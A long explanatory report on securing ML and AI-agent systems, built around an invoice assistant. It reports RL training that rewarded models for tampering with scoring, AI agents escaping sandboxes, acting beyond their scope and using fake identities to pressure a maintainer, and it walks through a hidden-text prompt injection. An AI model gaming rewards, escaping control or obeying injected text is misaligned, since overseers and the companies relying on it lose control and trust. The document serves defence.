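Closing the sandbox would not have prevented every incident. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access. Before such tests, Anthropic now wants to establish whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. Anthropic later wrote that its own pre-release audits had also not revealed misbehaviour this serious. It has added a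 test with a misconfigured environment and no legitimate solution.

### The gap around reinforcement learning

Some of OpenAI's early warnings came from training rather than testing. The NCSC's principles leave out reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task, the tools and the scoring program form the training environment. The NCSC says its principles may provide a foundation for reinforcement learning work, but that developers will probably need further precautions.

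The precautions for ordinary training data do not fully apply to reinforcement learning. A team can hash a file of labelled invoices, review a sample and restore last month's version. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions produce the examples during training, so nobody can inspect them beforehand. The team has to rely on the environment instead, and in particular has to assume that an honest attempt can succeed and that the score measures success.

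When either belief is wrong, training can reward cheating. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a task that is impossible because a file is missing, and in 20 of them it gets a high score by tampering with the scoring program. Those 20 are the only rewarded attempts, so training reinforces only tampering. The result resembles data poisoning, although no attacker has touched the data. One of the warnings at OpenAI began this way. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which depended on web links the agent could not open. The agent tried to break through the package service to reach them.

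Anthropic had been finding similar faults for months. In February it discarded three days of training because a model had learned to tailor its output to the scoring, for instance by addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. By spring its teams were producing environments faster than reviewers could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and introduced a common specification. It also required every repaired environment to pass a new review before further use. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in production for problems such as broken tasks and scores that a model could obtain by cheating. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

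To learn what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment suggests that faulty environments can cause this behaviour. It does not establish that they caused the real incidents, because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic describes faulty environments as at most a partial cause of the incidents.

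Much of the NCSC's advice on datasets would also work for environments. Each environment can have a named owner, a version history and a review before use, and Anthropic's new procedure comes close to this. Environments would also need some checks that a labelled file doesn't. Someone should solve each task honestly at least once, and look through the highest-scoring attempts for signs of cheating. The package service and any other program the agents share should count as part of the environment and go through the same review.

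## Which weaknesses should be dealt with first?

A threat model usually lists more weaknesses than a team has time or money to fix. The usual way to put them in order is to weigh each by its likelihood and its harm. For an attack that people may try many times, the expected yearly loss is

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

A sender could reword his invoices to evade the invoice assistant's fraud detection, or an attacker could inject payment instructions through hidden text. The figures below are invented.

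| Threat | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud evasion | 20 | 10% | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Injected payment instructions | 50 | 2% | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| The same, with a lower success rate | 50 | 0.4% | £40,000 | £8,000 |

On the first estimate, injected instructions cost four times as much as evasion. The two threats cost the same if injected instructions succeed 0.5 per cent of the time, and at 0.4 per cent evasion costs more. Few teams could say with confidence whether the true rate for their system is above or below 0.5 per cent.

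It takes a long time to learn from experience how often injection attempts succeed. With 50 attempts a year, the chance of a year without a successful injection is 36 per cent if the success rate is 2 per cent, and 82 per cent if it is 0.4 per cent, so such a year could happen at either rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, testers would need about 600 attempts with no successes, and their attempts would have to resemble those of real attackers.

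An average also does not show how large each loss is. Even at the lower rate, the company has an 18 per cent chance of losing £40,000 or more to injected instructions in a given year. A small firm that could not survive such a loss might reasonably deal with injection first, even though evasion costs more on average.

Ranking the fixes is often easier than ranking the threats. Suppose that checking every account number against the supplier register costs £3,000 a year and stops 90 per cent of injected payments. It saves £36,000 on the high estimate and £7,200 on the low one, so it is worth buying in both cases. Suppose also that making the fraud model harder to evade costs £8,000 a year and halves the losses from evasion. That saves only £5,000, which is less than it costs. The account check therefore comes first whichever threat is larger, and the team does not need to agree on the success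 rate before choosing it.

### Do real attackers use the methods that researchers study?

Estimates of an attack's likelihood depend on what attackers are willing and able to do. Many published evasion attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included staff from Meta and Norton, argued that real attackers instead use simple tactics against systems that rely on ML.

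Their evidence included 100 "evasive" phishing pages and an analysis of a 2021 contest in evading anti-phishing models. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports that they found small traces of adversarial inputs at a working phishing detector, none made with an existing published attack. This evidence is useful because it comes from a system in operation, but it covers only one kind of detector. A finished web page also doesn't always show how its maker arrived at it.

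*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeat the conclusion for software that looks for intruders on computer networks. Both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so they are not independent evidence. The 2026 paper also gives reasons for the conclusion. Outsiders normally cannot see such a detector's gradients or send it queries, and they cannot change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. Simple changes made blindly are more practical, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

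One reply is that attackers can do much the same thing without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best result and repeats. The researchers assume that this search would otherwise resemble their own, which used gradients, but they did not observe criminals doing it. Gradients helped the researchers find the parts of a file that mattered most, so a random search would probably need more attempts, and a limit on attempts would then hinder it more.

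A design that prevents attackers from computing gradients can still be unsafe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading ML conference and got round seven of them. Some defences had only made gradients hard to use, and attackers could still find the models' mistakes.

### How much access do outsiders have?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their AI projects, then compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

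A white-box attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. The conditions for white-box evasion existed in 4.1 per cent of the sample and those for black-box evasion in 34.6 per cent. Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6 per cent. These figures support Apruzzese and colleagues' point about gradients, but a third of the sample is still a large share to be open to the simpler black-box evasion.

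The number of queries that practitioners allowed also did not match the research. Of 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues reviewed, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8 per cent of practitioners allowed. About 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about 16 per cent set no limit. The invoice assistant has no limit either, unless the team restricts how often a sender can write.

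Research on poisoning also made generous assumptions about the attacker. Most papers assumed that he could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, but practitioners tended to get either a large share of their data from public sources or none. This criticism carries less weight now that Souly and colleagues have planted a backdoor by poisoning a tiny fraction of the data. Attackers can also tamper with a model before a company obtains it, and 48.1 per cent of practitioners said that they fine-tuned models from third parties.

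The survey measured opportunities for attack and does not show how often attackers try to use them. Practitioners described their own systems, a quarter of them left at least one of the access questions blank, and the sample leaned towards Europe and North America. The survey dates from 2023 and left out people who only used services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about prompt injection. The averages hardly matter for an individual team, because it can answer the same questions about its own system in an afternoon.

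### What incidents reveal about frequency

Records of real attacks should help in estimating how likely a weakness is to be exploited. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes ten cases, most of them recent, and none of them involves gradients.

Three cases concern ordinary software. In 2025, attackers linked to the state-aligned Lazarus Group published malicious code packages and used fake job tests to get developers to install them. A flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI systems, exposed thousands of installations. The date is uncertain because NCSC-IE gives January 2025 but links to a vulnerability record numbered for 2026. In 2024, attackers used flaws in Ray, another popular tool, to steal data from AI computing clusters.

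Two cases are prompt injections, one is the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, and the other four have no identified attacker. One of those four involves an agent that began mining cryptocurrency in 2025 without anyone asking it to.

The case most like the invoice assistant is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot discovered in 2025. An attacker could email instructions to someone whose assistant could read the mailbox. If the user then asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot could send private information from earlier chats to the attacker's server, without the user clicking on anything. NCSC-IE explains what the flaw made possible but names no victim. The case proves that such an attack can work, but it doesn't make the invoice team's figures of 50 attempts and 2 per cent any more certain.

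The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords and software flaws, fits the same pattern.

A list of incidents gives a rate of attack only if we also know how many systems were exposed and for how long. It also over-represents attacks that victims notice. A company usually notices when its computers stop working, but it may miss a fraud that got past its detection system, because the paid invoice looks like all the others.

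Catalogues of threats are also biased towards attacks that researchers like to publish. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats, of which 26 come from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 (59 per cent) from academic literature. It names a gradient-based attack among the dominant techniques, which partly reflects how many of the threats came from papers. In the ML software projects it examined, however, the most frequent problems were denial of service, poor checking of inputs and buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it.

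The ATLAS cases also need sorting. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) asks whether a real attacker would have had a motive, whether controls outside the model would largely have prevented the attack, and whether academics staged it. A fraudster plainly has a motive to attack the invoice assistant, so the useful question there is whether outside controls would largely prevent the attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* finds that attackers in the ATLAS evasion cases typically begin by looking for a source of feedback that they can query without limit. The invoice assistant's automatic "accepted" or "on hold" reply gives them such a source.

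A survey of people's concerns is a poor substitute for a count of attacks. NCSC-IE invited 77 people in the Irish public sector to take a survey, and 12 replied. Six were very concerned about risks from AI suppliers, and two were very concerned about model poisoning. If one person had answered differently, either percentage would have changed by about eight points.

The available evidence therefore supports fixing ordinary software faults and limiting prompt injection before spending heavily on defenses against gradient attacks. It does not show whether injection or simple rewording will cost the invoice team more.

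### Will AI agents make costly attacks worthwhile?

Attackers also weigh costs against gains. Suppose a specialist charges £50,000 to build a gradient attack that raises the success rate of fraud evasion from 10 to 40 per cent. Over 20 invoices of £5,000, the fraudster's expected takings rise from £10,000 to £40,000. The extra £30,000 does not cover the fee, so he keeps rewording invoices by hand. If an AI agent could do the specialist's work for £500, the attack would pay, and the company's expected loss from evasion would reach the high estimate for injected instructions. These figures are invented too, but they show how an attack that is too expensive for criminals now can become profitable when its price falls.

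An agent would also make simple attacks easier. If it lets the fraudster send 500 reworded invoices instead of 20, and 10 per cent still succeed, he can expect £250,000 without using gradients. He has a reason to improve his attempts only if the company limits their number or blocks the easy wordings. Harder attacks therefore become a higher priority as a team deals with the easy ones.

Some automated attacks already work without gradients. Foundjem and colleagues describe methods that prompt a model to compare several attempted inputs, then use its answers to improve the next attempt. An attacker needs only text and permission to send queries.

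In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency said that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. The agency is calling for more investment, and the summary of its forecast gives no figures for attackers' costs, but the forecast suggests that old, unrepaired faults will be among the first to be exploited.

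Cheaper labour does not by itself give an attacker access. An agent that cannot obtain a model cannot compute its gradients, although it may be able to build a substitute. A team that postpones a defence should record why. If the reason is that the attack costs too much, it needs checking every few months. If the reason is that nobody outside can query the model, it needs checking whenever the system's connections change.

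### Should the company keep its design secret?

A job advertisement that names the public parent model helps a fraudster, because attacks transfer between related models. The NCSC advises teams to minimise what an adversary knows, since reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack. It cites two ATLAS cases in which public information helped: the evasion of the email security company Proofpoint and the replication of the language model GPT-2.

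This appears to contradict a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the system but not the key. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea to computers in 1975 as the principle of open design, that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Attackers can learn a design from former employees, stolen files or repeated experiments, and changing a key is much easier than replacing a design.

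Keeping the name of a parent model secret protects a system far less than a secret key does. If 20 public models are plausible parents, a fraudster who doesn't know the right one can prepare an attack on each, which takes at most 20 times the work. An attacker guessing a 128-bit key would have about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. The company can also replace a leaked key within minutes, whereas changing the parent model requires repeating the fine-tuning and the tests. According to *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023), substitute models make the distinction between full-knowledge and black-box attacks far less relevant.

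Both pieces of advice can be right. The team should first judge its design as though the fraudster already has the parent model. If the expected loss is acceptable only while the parent model's name stays secret, the design fails the open-design test and needs another control, such as the account check. Once the design passes, leaving the name out of the advertisement does no harm and may slow the fraudster down.

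Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to follow in ML than in cryptography. Some ciphers withstand attackers who know everything except the key, but no known image classifier does so reliably. Even the best defended model in Bunzel's comparison misclassified about a quarter of attacked pictures. A company therefore has to meet Kerckhoffs's standard with the whole system rather than the model alone, and keeping the model secret is worth more than keeping a good cipher secret.

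The two principles conflict more seriously over disclosure. Outside researchers cannot report flaws in a design they are not allowed to examine, and customers cannot judge a product from its advertisements. In its guidance, the NCSC tells providers to embrace "radical transparency and accountability" and, a few pages later, to limit what adversaries learn. A supplier can partly reconcile the two aims by giving customers and hired testers, in confidence, the parent model's name, the known weaknesses and the test results. This still excludes independent researchers, so the supplier has to decide whether their help is worth more than the delay that secrecy causes an attacker.

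### Are late fixes really more expensive?

The NCSC says secure design from the start will prevent costly redesigns. Software engineers have long made a stronger claim, that a mistake in the requirements costs 50 or 100 times as much to fix late in a project as at the start. If that were true of every weakness, almost any early security work would pay for itself.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the claim to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm and related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. In one list of nine supposed studies, only one used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. More recent evidence was mixed. Some companies reported steep increases, but at NASA's Johnson Space Center certain minor defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

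The researchers then analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time and more than 47,000 defects. They divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it dealt with. This table gives the minutes per defect for a typical case (the median) and a slow one (the 90th percentile).

| Origin of the defect | Median, first review | Median, system test | Slow case, first review | Slow case, system test |
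|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | 42 | 126 |
| Design | 11 | 13 | 37 | 40 |
| Code | 10 | 13 | 35 | 47 |

Menzies and colleagues found that late repairs often took somewhat longer, but hardly any of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was a group of planning mistakes, whose median repair time tripled from 8 to 24 minutes when developers found them in the first tests of the code. The study found no general effect of delay, and nothing close to a hundredfold increase.

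Their data stop before delivery, which limits how far they apply to security. Attackers usually appear after delivery, when a repair may involve thousands of customers and losses have already begun. The projects were also mostly small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and all used a disciplined method that encourages early reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. Menzies and colleagues answer that older studies had reported large increases even before delivery, so it is informative that this study found none. This is a good reason to distrust the famous multiples, but it doesn't justify assuming that every late fix is cheap.

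None of the study's defect categories covers retraining a model, so an ML team has to estimate for each flaw how much harder it would be to fix later. Some late changes are easy. For example, the invoice team can reword its automatic reply, lower the limit on invoices from one address or add the account check without changing the model.

Flaws in the training data are harder to repair. Suppose the team discovers that someone has been changing verdicts in a file of 10,000 invoices. If the team has kept a version history, it can return to an earlier file and retrain. Otherwise, clerks may have to label every invoice again, which would take 333 hours at two minutes each. A flaw in the parent model can force the team to choose another parent and redo all the work built on the first. Permissions are also hard to withdraw once staff rely on them. If staff have let the assistant update suppliers'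 bank details for two years, removing that permission means designing a new procedure and training people to use it.

Some damage cannot be undone. If a released model has memorised private records, its maker can delete its own copy but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

The order of work can therefore depend on how much harder a defence becomes to add later. The team should start keeping a version history of the training file early, even if poisoning seems unlikely, because it cannot create last year's history after an attack. Adversarial training can wait longer because the team retrains its model every month anyway, so adding the defence later would take little more effort than adding it now. A developer whose model takes months to train should decide whether to use adversarial training before the training starts.

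## How can a design limit the harm when the model fails?

Even after a team has fixed its most urgent weaknesses, its model will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker may be the cause. The team therefore still needs to answer the NCSC's questions about how anyone would notice a sudden rise in errors and what the rest of the system would do. If a fraudster gets the invoice assistant to give a fraudulent invoice a low fraud score, any alarm that relies on that score will also miss the fraud.

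### Noticing a failure from outside

The simplest independent measure is a sample. Each week a clerk could pick 200 of the roughly 2,300 invoices the assistant has handled at random, and check them against purchase orders and delivery notes without looking at the assistant's verdicts. If the assistant normally gets 2 per cent wrong, the clerk will find four mistakes in an average week. An alarm set at nine mistakes would go off by chance about once a year. If a faulty update tripled the error rate to 6 per cent, the alarm would have an 85 per cent chance of going off in the first week.

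The sample is much less likely to catch a careful fraudster. If he gets five false invoices through in a week, the sample has a 63 per cent chance of missing all of them. Bank statements, suppliers' complaints and overspent budgets may reveal the fraud, but often only after several weeks. The design therefore also has to limit how much money a failure can lose before anyone notices it.

The team also needs a plan for when the alarm goes off. The team can stop the assistant's proposals and send invoices to the clerks in order of due date. At five minutes each, 10,000 invoices a month would take 833 hours, or about six full-time clerks, so someone has to decide in advance which suppliers can wait.

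### Rules, limits and permissions

The account check from the threat model is a fixed rule on the model's output, and it works only if the supplier register is correct. If a fraudster calls the company, poses as a supplier and persuades an employee to change the bank details in the register, the fraudster's account will pass the check.

A value limit works even when the account is in the register. The payment tool might release no more than £20,000 a day in total to suppliers who joined the register in the last three months. The most the company can lose to new suppliers is then

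daily limit × days until someone stops the payments

If someone reviews the bank statement every five working days, the most that can be lost is £100,000, however badly the model fails. A daily review cuts that to £20,000. The limit has to apply to total payments, because a limit of £5,000 per invoice would let through any number of invoices for £4,999. A fraudster can still get around the limit by waiting three months, and an honest new supplier with a large bill must wait for someone to approve an exception.

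Least privilege means giving each component only the access that its task needs. The assistant can already read the register but not change it. The team could also limit its lookups to the supplier whose address the email came from, so that a successful injection would expose one firm's details instead of thousands.

Giving an AI agent broad permissions saves work but can increase the harm if an attacker gains control of them. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security agency, and its partners in the other "Five Eyes" countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published guidance on AI agents. It describes an imaginary company whose procurement agent has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and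 inherits the agent's permissions, which allow him to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

An agent with read-only access can still leak a secret. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that it needs only three things to do so: access to private information, outside text that may contain instructions, and a way to send something out. The invoice assistant needs the first two to do its job. It can send information out only through the automatic reply, so the team should limit that reply to a few fixed sentences and not let the model write it.

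If the assistant, the retraining job and the payment tool have separate identities, an investigator can tell which of them opened a record, and blocking one doesn't block the others. Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief, since an access key that expires after ten minutes will no longer work when someone finds it in an old log. They offer little protection against prompt injection, because the assistant acts on the hidden instruction while its own credential is valid.

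Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC suggests keeping credentials away from the agent altogether. A proxy, a program between the agent and the service it uses, adds the credential to each request. The agent then has no credential to leak, but it can still make harmful requests through the proxy, so the service has to check whether each request is allowed. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn against making that check only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an old permission that no longer fits the situation.

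### When approval becomes a habit

Requiring a clerk to approve every payment the assistant proposes is a strong control only if he checks each one properly. Checking 10,000 proposals a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, so a busy department will probably approve most of them at a glance. If ten of the 10,000 are fraudulent, a clerk who approves everything without looking is still right 99.9 per cent of the time, and his ordinary work gives him no sign that he has stopped paying attention.

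Fewer requests for approval would leave the clerk more time for each. The payment tool could require approval only for new suppliers, recently changed accounts and amounts well above the usual. If those made up 4 per cent of invoices and included eight of the ten frauds, the clerk would have 400 proposals to check, which would take 20 hours, and one in 50 would be fraudulent instead of one in 1,000. But the other two frauds would reach the bank with no human check, and the retraining job would have fewer confirmed examples.

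The clerk should see the original invoice beside the purchase order and the supplier's last few payments, all of which ordinary software can fetch without the model. If he sees only the assistant's summary, a hidden instruction can make the assistant falsify both the summary and the payment. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision can skip approval.

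Approval can fail for organisational reasons. Information Security Buzz quotes Steven Swift, managing director of the security firm Suzu Labs, as saying that people nominally accountable for an agent can easily blame the AI. A clerk who expects to blame the assistant has less reason to read carefully before approving, and a manager who counts approvals per hour makes this worse.

Human review does sometimes succeed. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, recounts the August incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents under test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. They created fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer caught the attempt. ICAEW takes this as a sign that vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are very capable. One success is weak evidence for that,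 and a maintainer who reviews code from strangers has more reason to be suspicious than a clerk with 400 routine bills.

### Stopping the system

The last control is a switch that halts everything. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model. In the invoice system, the payment tool is the natural place for the switch, because all outgoing money passes through it.

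Using the stop switch has no effect on payments the bank has already made. If the payment tool holds approved payments until the next morning, the company has some hours to cancel them, and suppliers wait at most one more day. The switch also needs an owner who is allowed to use it at night without asking the finance director. People hesitate to press a button that leaves every supplier unpaid, which is another reason to prepare the manual fallback.

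### One malicious invoice and a single model

The controls described so far treat the model as a closed box and put checks around it. In a language-model agent, the team can also choose which parts of the system receive untrusted text.

Suppose an early version of the assistant gives one model tools to look up suppliers, propose payments and write emails. A registered supplier, Hartley Paper, sends an invoice for £1,840. The invoice also contains instructions for the assistant, in white text on the white page, to look up the prices of a competitor, Norwood Print, include them in its reply, and propose a payment of £4,840. A clerk asks the assistant to deal with the invoice.

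1. The model receives the clerk's request and the company's instructions, then opens the email. The hidden text is now in the model's input alongside the instructions.
2. If the model follows the hidden text, it looks up Norwood Print. The register answers, because the assistant has permission to look up suppliers.
3. The model emails Norwood's prices to Hartley. This breaks no rule either, since the assistant may write to suppliers.
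4. The model proposes £4,840 to Hartley's account. The account check passes, because the account really is Hartley's.

Only the clerk's approval now protects the money, and the prices have already gone.

### Patterns that keep reading and acting apart

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that some injections will succeed. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the design must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, and they describe six ways to do this.

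| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through the results, but the model cannot use them either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as an amount |
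| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program calls the tools | Falsify the data that the program handles |
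| Context minimisation | The system removes text, such as the user's request, once a later step no longer needs it | Influence the steps before the removal |

Map-reduce suits the accounts department's monthly totals. If a separate model call reads each invoice and returns only an amount, Hartley's hidden text can falsify only Hartley's amount, not the other 9,999. An action selector never reads an invoice, so it cannot process one, but it could help a clerk who types "show me what is overdue".

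These patterns deliberately give up generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents built for one application. Their ten case studies show how a designer would combine the patterns and how the trade-offs differ by application. Restricting access to documentation would limit a software engineering agent far more than an invoice assistant.

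### The same invoice in CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. The planning model receives the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but never the email. For "pay today's invoice from Hartley Paper and tell them it has arrived", it might write:

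    email    = find_email(sender="Hartley Paper", date=today)
    amount   = reader(email, "total amount due", type=number)
    supplier = look_up("Hartley Paper")
    propose_payment(supplier.account, amount)
    reply(email, "Your invoice has arrived.")

The interpreter runs the first line and passes the email to the second model, the reader, which has no tools and must return a number. Only the reader receives the hidden text. The text may include a request for Norwood's prices, but the reader cannot look anything up, and no line of the program looks them up either. The reply is a fixed sentence that the planner wrote before anyone opened the email. The leak in the single-model version therefore cannot happen, even if the reader fully obeys the hidden text.

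The reader can still return 4,840 instead of 1,840. CaMeL improves on simply using two models because its interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it. When the program calculates a new value from old ones, the labels carry over. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against policies that the company has written in code. One policy might require account numbers to come from the register. Another might allow an amount from an email only if it matches the purchase order, and otherwise refer it to the clerk.

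The labels matter even more if the clerk carelessly writes "pay the account shown on the invoice". The planner will then write a program that takes the account number from the email, so the fraudster can supply his own account without changing the plan. The policy blocks the payment because the label shows that the number came from a stranger.

### How far the guarantee goes

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the program and that no action runs if it violates a policy. This holds however poorly either model resists injection, provided that the interpreter is correct, the policies cover the dangerous actions, and the request really comes from the clerk. If the clerk pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into his request, he gives whoever wrote it access to the planner.

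CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, but not whether the data is true. If the clerk asks for a summary of a contract, text in the contract can make the model that reads it leave out a penalty clause, and CaMeL will deliver the false summary. The fraudster can also still reword an invoice to lower its fraud score, since that requires no injected instruction.

A correct program can still leak information through its behaviour. If a program opens a page on an outside website once for every overdue bill, the website's owner can learn how many bills are overdue by counting the visits. Debenedetti and colleagues discuss such side channels and offer a stricter mode that closes some of them but is less convenient to use. They also recognise that users who are asked for approval too often will start to give it without checking carefully.

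AgentDojo tests agents on tasks that include office work, banking and travel booking. In the latest version of the CaMeL paper, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of these tasks with its guarantee in place, against 84 per cent for an undefended system. That is a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended system could do. The additional model calls and policy checks also make CaMeL more expensive to build and run.

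The loss for a particular company may be larger or smaller. It is likely to be greatest where the next step depends on what a document contains, as in "read this email and do what it asks", because the planner has to choose the steps before the email has been read. Invoices are at the other extreme because the steps are the same every time. The team could write the five-line program itself, have a colleague review it and do without the planning model. A language model would then only read amounts and dates, and the design would keep most of CaMeL's protection with very little of its complexity.

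### The official advice of 2026

The Five Eyes guidance of 1 May, recorded in NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), mainly recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. ASD's ACSC and its partners also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. An assistant that could pay invoices by itself would be hard to reconcile with this advice. One that only reads invoices and proposes payments fits it better, though suppliers' bank details are still sensitive.

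Several of the recommendations resemble the research designs. The agencies propose separate "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, with clear boundaries between them. These roles correspond to the planner, the reader and the payment tool. The agencies also recommend that agents not be able to extend their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions.

The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions of moderate importance, and by a human as well for important ones. Approval by several agents may add less safety than it seems to, because attacks often transfer between related models. If a hidden instruction fools each of two models 2 per cent of the time, it fools both in 0.04 per cent of attempts when the failures are independent. The rate could be close to 2 per cent if both agents use the same parent model and read the same invoice. A second check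 adds more safety if it uses different information, such as the purchase order, than if it reads the same invoice again.

On 20 August the NCSC followed with an interim post, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that formal guidance will replace the post. The NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to rely on the model's own safeguards. People can approve each action beforehand ("in the loop"), watch and intervene ("on the loop") or take no part. Agents should always run in a sandbox, with network connections denied unless the task requires them.

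The post grades network restriction in four levels, which Heaton lists. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice system.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Where it fits in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Nowhere, because no part of the task needs it |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | The payment tool, which must reach the bank, and the intake program, which must reach the mail server |
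| 3 | Only the service that runs the model | The reader, if the company rented a commercial model |
| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model inside the sandbox | The reader and the retraining job, since the company has its own copy of the model |

Splitting the system therefore allows much tighter limits than treating it as one agent. A single agent that read invoices, wrote emails and sent payments would need level 2 for everything, including the part that handles strangers' text.

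An approved list can still allow leaks if it includes a mail server, because the server will carry a message to anyone. Heaton is therefore too optimistic in describing the list at level 2 as the control that closes the route for leaks. The team has to restrict what the agent can send as well as where it can send it. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a connection that their task required, and an approved list would have included that connection.

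The NCSC also grades compute isolation, meaning how far the agent's programs are separated from other work. Turner describes a scale that runs from no isolation, where the agent runs alongside other workloads, to dedicated hardware. No isolation is unsuitable for the invoice reader, since opening strangers' PDFs is risky even without a language model. Dedicated hardware would be hard to justify for a program that reads amounts and dates. A reasonable choice would be a separate virtual machine that the team deletes and rebuilds every night. The payment tool belongs on another machine, so that an attacker who takes over the reader's machine with a malicious PDF does not also gain the connection to the bank.

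A more capable agent may find flaws in the sandbox itself, so the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run, even though no route had been planted. This suggests that relying on a single barrier is risky. It does not prove that the models could do the same to a real company, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the simulated network and a misconfigured router gave them an easier start.

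### Do the limits defeat the purpose?

People buy agents to handle tasks that nobody has planned in detail, and every control here removes some of that benefit. Approved lists stop an agent from finding an unexpected source, fixed plans stop it from changing course, and approvals make it wait for a person. AISI had a good reason to give its agents internet access in the tests that went wrong, since real attackers have it too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. It tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design before resuming most of them around 1 October.

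Caution can also favour attackers. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says defenders cannot use agents as freely as attackers do, because attackers do not mind breaking things. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he concludes that AI-enabled attacks may grow faster than automated defence. He proposes rating each defensive action by its risk and automating the least risky first. The least risky actions often advise a person and leave the system unchanged.

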